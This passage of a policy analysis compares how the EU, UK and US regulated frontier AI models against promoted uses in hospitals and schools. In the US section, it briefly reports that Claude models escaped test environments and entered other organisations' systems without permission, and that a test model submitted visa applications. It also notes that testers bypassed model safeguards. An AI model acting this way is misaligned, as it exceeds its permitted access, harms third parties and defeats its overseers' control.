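EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus kept these dates and gave the AI Office more duties, including sole supervision of most systems that a developer builds on its own model. The Office may inspect premises and impose daily penalties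 in such cases.

It is easier to confirm what powers regulators have than whether they use them. The European AI Board, which brings together national officials, met on 17 September to discuss enforcement priorities and recent incidents. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's newsletter, likens the agenda to that of a regulator with a caseload. An agenda is weak evidence of an active caseload, and a published decision against a developer would be much stronger.

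Other signs suggest that the regime is still taking shape. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for technical standards for models, according to European Parliament Research, so developers rely on the code of practice, which does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that standards would. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers how to interpret the code's requirement that a company decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks its systemic risks. The Commission was still clarifying this basic question 15 months after the duties began, though the question concerns how a developer would control a dangerous model.

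### Why the hospital and school rules waited

The EU wrote rules for hospitals and schools before rules for frontier models, as the crowding-out argument predicts, but the frontier-model rules took effect first. As of December 2026, developers must test frontier models for their ability to help with weapons, while the duties on exam-marking software don't apply until December 2027 and those on diagnostic devices until August 2028.

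The Omnibus attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, so the delay doesn't show that the EU cares more about frontier risk. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard for the Act appeared only in October 2026. Model rules were less exposed to these problems because a code of practice was ready and the Commission enforces those rules itself. They had also been in force for three months when the Commission proposed the delay, so postponing them would have meant withdrawing duties that companies already had.

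The Omnibus came only six weeks after the Apply AI Strategy, but it gave all Annex III uses the same 16-month delay, including policing, migration and hiring, which nobody presents as showcases of AI's benefits. If promotion had caused the delay, promoted sectors should have received a longer one than others. This counts against the claim that promoters go easy on what they promote, which advocates of the crowding-out argument could fall back on because it is closer to the record of the Atomic Energy Commission.

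Industry pressure explains more. The deal was held up by a dispute over products, and European manufacturers sell many of them, whereas most companies subject to the systemic-risk rules are American or Chinese. European politicians therefore risk relatively little by supporting model rules, as long as no European developer has much to lose. France and Germany resisted those rules in 2023, when they thought the rules would hurt their own developers.

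The model rules are in place while protection against biased hiring software is delayed, and critics who blame frontier warnings can also cite this timetable. The delay would count as crowding out only if work on models had slowed work on uses, but different people did the two jobs. Independent experts drafted the code of practice for models, while the standards bodies' committees worked on standards for uses. Those committees were behind schedule, or at least unlikely to meet their first deadline, before drafting of the code began in autumn 2024.

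If the standards are ready in 2027 and lawmakers postpone the rules for schools and hospitals again, that delay would be more revealing than the first, because late standards would no longer explain it.

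## United Kingdom: public-service showcases and frontier testing

Unlike the EU, Britain has no general law on AI. Existing regulators handle AI in their own sectors, and a government institute tests the most capable models with the agreement of the companies that make them. Ministers have also promoted AI in hospitals, schools and council offices. The British record can help show whether a government can promote AI in public services and still take the risks of the most capable models seriously. That judgment depends partly on whether testing without legislation counts as regulation.

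### The Action Plan and the Exemplars

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025. It contains 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford, many of them on computing power, data, skills and adoption. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote the foreword to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), and the first benefit he named was "preventing illness in our NHS", ahead of new companies and scientific discovery. *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a shift from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, points out in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) that the plan did not go into detail on possible AI legislation. The plan did recommend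 continued support for the institute that tests frontier models. In January 2026, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* reported that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions.

The AI Exemplars are the showcase projects, and the government launched them in 2025 under the prime minister's name. The UK government's *AI Exemplars programme* lists the projects, and the UK government's *Prime Minister's AI exemplars* separates those on trial in August 2025 from those already spreading more widely. These are some of the main ones:

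| Project | What it does | Stage in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diagnostics | Helps clinicians to spot conditions such as lung cancer on scans | Expanding |
| Discharge summaries | Drafts the documents that hospitals write when a patient leaves, for a clinician to approve | Pilot |
| Education content store | Supplies material for AI tools that teachers use | Expanding |
| GOV.UK Chat | Answers questions about government services | Expanding |
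| Extract | Turns old planning documents and maps into data | Pilot |

Another Exemplar forecasts demand in accident and emergency departments, and the UK government says it has helped 50 NHS organisations plan for winter. The government has also promised schools AI tutoring tools by the end of 2027.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said on a hospital visit that getting such projects right across government could unlock £45 billion in productivity gains, as Healthcare Management's *AI to cut paperwork to free up doctors' time for patients* reported. That figure came from a government review of what full digitisation of the public sector might save each year, so most of it has little to do with the Exemplars. The UK government estimates that planning officers spend 250,000 hours a year checking documents by hand. If Extract saved all of those hours, at an assumed cost of £30 an hour,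 it would save £7.5 million a year, or one six-thousandth of £45 billion.

The Government Digital Service reviewed the programme in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), but it helps to run the programme, so the review is not independent. Outside evidence on the scan-reading software is mixed. In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, wanted more research before hospitals routinely used AI to read chest X-rays of patients referred by family doctors. Researchers led by Angus Ramsay at University College London later followed 66 NHS trusts that were buying chest-scan software. Contracts took four to ten months longer than planned, and in June 2025 a third of the trusts were still not using the tools on patients. These findings don't show that the software fails to find tumours.

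### An institute for testing frontier models

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. According to The Independent, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to study risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which others in government were addressing (UK government, 2025).

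Kyle insisted that the work "won't change". In a written statement to the UK Parliament, he said that the new name reflected what the team had always done. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, was "deeply concerned". Bias, which left the remit, is an application risk, the kind that matters most to hospitals and schools. If showcases were pushing frontier risk aside, one would expect the agency to drop frontier risks and keep bias.

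In a December 2025 report on trends, the institute said that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its testers also found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although this took more than seven hours for one newer model, compared with ten minutes for an older one. By late 2026 two OpenAI systems had beaten the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) describes the test as a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses.

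### What testing and showcases cost

The institute's American counterpart is allocated about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That implies the institute's budget is about $80 million a year, or some £60 million at recent exchange rates.

Ministers have announced smaller sums for individual showcases. These include £21 million in 2023 for software that reads chest scans, £11 million in 2025 for a trial of AI in breast screening with nearly 700,000 women, and £4 million in 2024 for the education content store. The three total £36 million over several years, which is less than the institute costs in one year. This comparison somewhat understates spending on the showcases, because departments also pay for staff, computers and data platforms that the showcases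 use.

The 2025 Spending Review gave the wider Action Plan £2 billion. Spread evenly over four years, that would be £500 million a year, about eight times the institute's budget. Much of it was for computing power, which the institute's researchers also need. The 2026 Budget then added £500 million for frontier testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to testing. There is no evidence in these figures that cancer screening has left frontier testing short of money.

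### The law that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, said in July 2024 that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but the accompanying list of bills did not include an AI bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now planned a more comprehensive bill, which would also cover copyright and would not be ready before the next King's Speech.

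By late 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer, and no frontier bill had appeared. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal right of access to models, any duty to report incidents and any power to halt a release. The committee wanted legislation on known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

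Twelve days later, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees. He said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and warned of AI that improves itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" around four guardrails. One is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. Another is that the public can trust AI to be "built for science and medicine" and kept from bad actors, which brings the flagship narrative into a proposal on frontier risk. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, to "unlock the opportunities" and manage the dangers.

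On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out the domestic law more plainly. In a BBC interview reported by Constantin, he said no single country could pass such a law and Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried. He also opposed legally requiring independent testing of models before release, days after the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, called for such testing to become the norm. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Liam Byrne, the Labour chairman of the committee behind the November report, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

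Reynolds's argument about access combines two worries. The first is that companies would stop selling their best models in Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice and still sell there, which counts against this worry, but Britain is a much smaller market with less bargaining power. The second, which Constantin attributes to officials, is that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. This is harder to dismiss, because companies give that access voluntarily. A British law could make testing a condition of sale in Britain, but it couldn't easily cover a model that a Californian laboratory doesn't release.

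### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illicitly resold access to commercial ones, with software that professional testers had written to probe their clients' defences. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC saw faster, cheaper and more persistent searches for old kinds of weakness but no new kinds, and thought good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agency had warned of such a rise three weeks earlier.

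An attack that week on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, illustrated the warning by cutting people off from online benefits services. Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not finished their work. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens rules for essential services such as health and energy and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government also promised an amendment committing it to review whether the bill should cover its own services, so the department was apparently not certain to fall under the new rules.

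These measures mostly bind the likely victims of attacks. That fits the NCSC's diagnosis, since a law on frontier developers would have little effect on criminals who use open models released abroad. But ministers had already begun to seek powers over developers as well. On 19 October they tabled an amendment to the same bill on AI security incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it will let the government learn how such incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. If Smith is right, Britain may get part of the frontier law that Reynolds rejects as a cyber security measure. The amendment came before both the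 NCSC's report and the attack on the benefits department, so neither can have caused it.

### Whether testing counts as regulation

*The Government of Risk* (Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, 2001) divides risk control into three tasks: setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour. The British state handles these tasks differently for flagship applications than for frontier models.

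| Task | Software that reads cancer scans | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Medical device regulations | Companies' own policies; the AI Security Institute is to propose international standards |
| Gathering information | Manufacturers must report serious incidents | The institute tests models if companies agree |
| Changing behaviour | The medicines regulator can order a product off the market | Persuasion |

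By this measure the institute does one of the three tasks well. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the institute "is not a regulator", because voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model or any action when the company and the testers disagree about its safety. A medicines inspector with the same powers would have to ask a manufacturer for a sample and could only advise it to stop selling a dangerous drug.

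The institute's tests can still change what people do. After the two OpenAI models beat its hardest test, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk and expose less of their equipment to the internet. Companies may also fix flaws that the testers show them before release, which benefits the public. But the organisations that acted on the NCSC's advice were potential victims of attacks rather than AI developers, and a developer that found a delay too expensive could release its model anyway. Such testing is a valuable input to regulation, but Britain has not yet built the rest of the regulatory system.

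### Did the showcases displace the law?

The timing gives the displacement reading some support. Ministers launched the Action Plan in January 2025, renamed the institute in February, and were reported ten days later to be delaying the bill. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that, on the day of the renaming, the government also announced a deal with Anthropic to help transform public services. A company that the promised law would have covered was now helping with the showcase. Yet President Trump had taken office in the same few weeks, and the delay was reportedly because of his administration. The reasons since then have been copyright, international agreement and access to models, and ministers have not argued that testing rules would delay cancer scans.

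The other reading, that the government split the work between promoting AI and testing it, fits more of the record. The Action Plan recommended growing the institute. Kyle told Parliament that the promised prosperity depended on mitigating AI's risks, and his successors have kept paying for the tests and publicising alarming results. A government that had lost interest in frontier risk would be unlikely to put it at the top of its G20 agenda. The weakness of the arrangement is that the testers have less power than the promoters. The promoters have projects, partners and 50 actions to complete, while the testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. The business secretary who rejected the law also runs a department responsible for innovation and growth, which creates the same conflict between promoting and regulating that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission.

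The showcases may still affect the law because some depend on American suppliers. Extract runs on Google's Gemini, and early trials of GOV.UK Chat used an OpenAI model, so losing access to American models would damage some of the government's own flagships. But the scan readers and emergency-department forecasts don't need frontier models, and Reynolds spoke of Britain's access in general. The institute may be a more direct obstacle to the law. Its early access is voluntary and useful, and officials risk losing it if they regulate the companies that grant it.

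## United States: from deregulation to review of frontier models

Between 2023 and 2026 the United States required companies to report on their most powerful AI models, dropped the requirement, and then asked companies to let the government examine such models before release. Presidents Biden and Trump both promoted AI's uses in medicine, education and science during this period, so the timing of the policy changes can help test whether promoting these flagship uses weakens oversight of frontier models. If it does, oversight should have weakened during or after the promotion, and officials should sometimes have mentioned cures when they explained why. If rivalry, company pressure or incidents matter more, the policy changes should have come close to events of those kinds.

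### Biden's order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power. The order applied mainly to the government, according to *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, its entry in CSET's AGORA archive. For powerful models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report on the training, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests.

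For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. The company EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model it released in 2024. That was ten times the biological threshold but a hundredth of the general one. Contrary to what the crowding-out argument predicts, the order therefore set its strictest threshold for the science behind drug discovery, one of AI's most advertised benefits.

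Biden promoted flagship applications in the same document. He told the health department to support research on AI in medicine, the Energy Department to use AI in planning the electricity grid and dealing with climate change, and the Education Department to produce guidance for schools. The order's reasons included competition and the search for cures, along with everyday harms such as fraud and bias, and threats to national security such as attacks.

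In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect the required reports every quarter, but it had not adopted the rule when Biden left office.

### Repeal first, showcases later

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (notes to the federal AI statute, CounselStack, *Definitions*). Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order did not promise any particular AI application. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to test models that companies volunteered.

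Trump's orders promoting flagship uses of AI came after the repeal. In April 2025 he signed one on AI education, which set up a White House task force and a national student competition, and told the Education Department to explain how schools could spend federal grants on AI tutoring. Its drafters worried that young Americans would lack AI skills and the country would lose its lead. In September he signed an order on childhood cancer, which Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* lists among his other orders as "Unlocking Cures for Pediatric Cancer with Artificial Intelligence".

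Between the two, in July, the administration published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. The plan promised new drugs, new materials and new ways to produce energy, and criticised healthcare's slow adoption of AI, which it attributed partly to distrust and complicated regulation. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, stresses the plan's concern with foreign adversaries and lists export controls, protection of intellectual property and security screening among the plan's main tools. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes three orders issued with the plan, which covered ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy, faster approval of data centres, and exports of American AI.

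On frontier risk, the plan recommended that CAISI evaluate whether the most capable models could help with cyberattacks or weapons development, and it called for research on controlling AI systems. One passage on biology mentioned both cures for disease and the synthesis of harmful pathogens. To address the pathogen risk, the plan recommended requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. But nearly all of these measures were instructions to agencies or conditions on grants, and none created a duty for companies that develop models.

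The federal case for AI still included testing for weapons risks but no longer included climate, one of the usual flagship applications. Biden had presented climate as a field in which AI would help, whereas the Action Plan rejected "radical climate dogma" and directed officials to remove references to climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risk.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025, is the largest of these showcases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) presents it as a way to combine the national laboratories' scientists, supercomputers and data in one research system. The order, which Ballotpedia reproduces, begins with a race for "global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields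 including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 240 days to review robotic laboratories that could run AI-directed experiments.

The Genesis order deals mostly with the risks of theft and intrusion. It requires cybersecurity, protection of classified data, compliance with export controls and vetting of the platform's users. Vetting would make it harder for a terrorist to use the platform, but the order does not mention that AI-directed biology could help someone design a pathogen. Of all the American documents, the order comes closest to the pattern the crowding-out argument describes, in which a flagship's sponsors pass over its own misuse risk. However, the omission concerns one programme, and the Action Plan had addressed the same danger four months earlier.

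Trump signed another AI order that year, on 11 December, to discourage state AI laws. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the December order created a Justice Department task force to litigate over those laws. Its text refers to "national and economic security and dominance" and describes Biden's order as an attempt to paralyse the industry (White House, 2025).

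### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. According to Cameron, the company thought it too dangerous to release to the public, and gave access only to selected partners such as large technology companies and banks. By 2 June it had extended access to another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

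On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. The next day the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such testing, called Mythos a "wakeup call" in its statement *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). The institute had an interest in crediting Mythos, but Cameron also reports that the model partly inspired the first draft of the order.

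Trump planned to sign that draft on 21 May but then refused. It would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* cites two Politico reports. According to one, Trump rejected the draft after talking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser. According to the other, the administration had split into three camps. Sacks wanted few restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led a group that wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries might turn them into weapons. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look. Taft attributes the postponement to worries about American competitiveness, so concern about foreign rivals was a reason both for tighter limits and for delaying the order.

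Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order with a window of 30 days instead of 90. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
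2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen the defences of essential services before the model spreads.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though many accounts describe them as coming before public release. If a company planned to give banks access on 1 September and the public access on 1 October, the government's 30 days would begin on 2 August, two months before public release. The order also rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

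A small model that proved very good at hacking could count as a covered frontier model, even though it would have fallen below Biden's training-compute threshold. But a model that was dangerous only because it could help design pathogens would not count, because agencies test only for hacking ability.

In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House justified the order by cybersecurity, protection of infrastructure and America's global lead in AI. It did not mention new medicines. The order and the White House's summary both mention hospitals, but as possible targets for hackers. Rural hospitals are listed with community banks and local utilities as institutions whose operators are to get help with AI-enabled defences. A minister promoting AI would normally describe how rural hospitals could benefit from diagnostic software.

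Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the order, and LaCasse quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying it "gets the balance right". The companies under review may have approved because they had influenced the terms, though they might equally have thought the proposal sensible. On 3 and 4 August the White House went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026).

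### A new name, an accord and a deadline for auditors

During the summer, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar testing incidents. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026), cites "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. ARI and the Center for AI Safety's political arm signed it, as did Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, which mostly work on everyday harms to children and consumers. Their joint support is evidence against the idea that concern about catastrophe competes with concern about ordinary harms.

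Trump's response on 29 September had two parts. In the first, he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The legal definition stayed the same, existing rules and contracts were exempt, and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Politico described the order as an attempt to "rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

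On that reading, the renaming was meant to promote the power of the technology itself rather than its use in hospitals or schools. It may also have backfired, since people who fear extinction use the new name for the thing they fear.

The second part was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should have:

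- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

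The accord creates no legal duties, although it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino connects the hacking clause to the summer's incidents.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to carry the accord forward (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", which seems to cover loss of control. It is also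 building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other failures. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification or a failure to take responsibility, but its first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Clayton may instead let the industry set up a body to regulate itself, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

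In early December the Force and the six companies agreed on dates. These come from a White House statement that Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reproduces:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, sign up an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
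| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic company rules for those controls, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

A company can meet the deadline for auditors by signing a contract, because nobody has set a date by which the auditor must finish. The promises also let the company choose and pay its own auditor, which is an obvious conflict of interest. Krywko (2026) writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

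### State laws on frontier models

States had begun to legislate on frontier models before Mythos existed. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to prevent catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly's analysis of a later bill, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, which is the standard argument for use-based rules. He also worried that the bill might hold back innovation for the public good. This is about as close as any official came to citing flagship applications against frontier rules, though he gave no specific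 examples from medicine or education.

Congress nearly stopped the states from trying again. The House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in May 2025. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate's commerce committee then made compliance a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed the removal, was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can copy. Neither concern has much to do with frontier risk, but the vote left states free to regulate that too.

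Less than three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Kris Yotam's wiki entry on the act calls it the first American law on catastrophic AI risk. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The model could do so by helping with weapons, by committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control. Unlike SB 1047, the act does not let the state stop a release.

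New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in such laws that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, despite opposition from the federal government.

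SB 53 and the RAISE Act came before the incidents of 2026, so those incidents cannot have caused them. California passed SB 53 even though its 2023 report on AI had praised the technology's uses in public services, so promoting AI did not prevent regulation. The states that host the companies acted while the federal government was telling states to stop regulating AI, so fear of losing the AI race did not prevent frontier rules either, although it may have kept them mild.

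### From a freeze to licensing in Congress

By September 2025 the freeze on state laws was under discussion again in Congress, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). An attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill failed, and Trump signed his December order soon afterwards.

On 4 June 2026, two days after the order on frontier models, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, including their plans for models that circumvent oversight inside the company, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, states could not regulate the development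 of AI models for three years, although they could still regulate their use. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a post by a supporter, adds that licensed outside organisations would audit large developers twice a year, and describes the draft as a "visibility" bill, not a "control" bill.

The draft borrowed California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it omitted the condition that the harm come from a single incident. If a model made possible twenty cyberattacks that each caused $60 million of damage, the $1.2 billion total could count as a catastrophe under the draft but not under the state laws. Obernolte presented the draft as a way to promote innovation and keep America's lead, while Trahan stressed threats to national security, safety and jobs. Safety groups welcomed the draft's attention to loss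 of control but opposed its limits on the states.

On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators disagreed over who would test the models. Cruz described the subject of the talks as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. One obstacle was that the midterm elections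 had left the Senate almost no time to legislate.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
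|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and a Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government standards before use, even inside the company | Each advanced model needs approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

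The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, goes furthest on loss of control. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research, and so in effect ban fully automated AI development. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. They also describe MONITOR's licensing as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, companies have less freedom to refuse the voluntary review than the June order implies.

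Democrats take control of Congress in January, which makes such bills more likely to pass, but the president, who wants companies to police themselves, could veto them. As of early December, the United States has no federal statute on frontier models.

### Cures, rivalry and attacks

The reasons that officials gave for each federal step, in their documents or in press reports of the decision, were as follows:

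| Date | Step | Reasons | Effect on frontier oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's order | Medicine and climate, American leadership, weapons and cyberattacks | Compulsory reports |
| January 2025 | Repeal | Dominance, burdens on industry | Reports end |
| April 2025 | Education order | Tutoring and skills, American leadership | None |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | New drugs and materials, rivalry, weapons and cyberattacks | Voluntary tests continue |
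| November 2025 | Genesis Mission | Scientific discovery, rivalry | None |
| December 2025 | Order on state laws | Dominance, cost of differing laws | Pressure on states |
| 21 May 2026 | Draft order withdrawn | Competitiveness | Twelve-day delay, shorter review |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on frontier models | Cyberattacks, dominance | Voluntary review |
| 29 September 2026 | Accord | Hacking by models, biological and chemical threats | Company promises |
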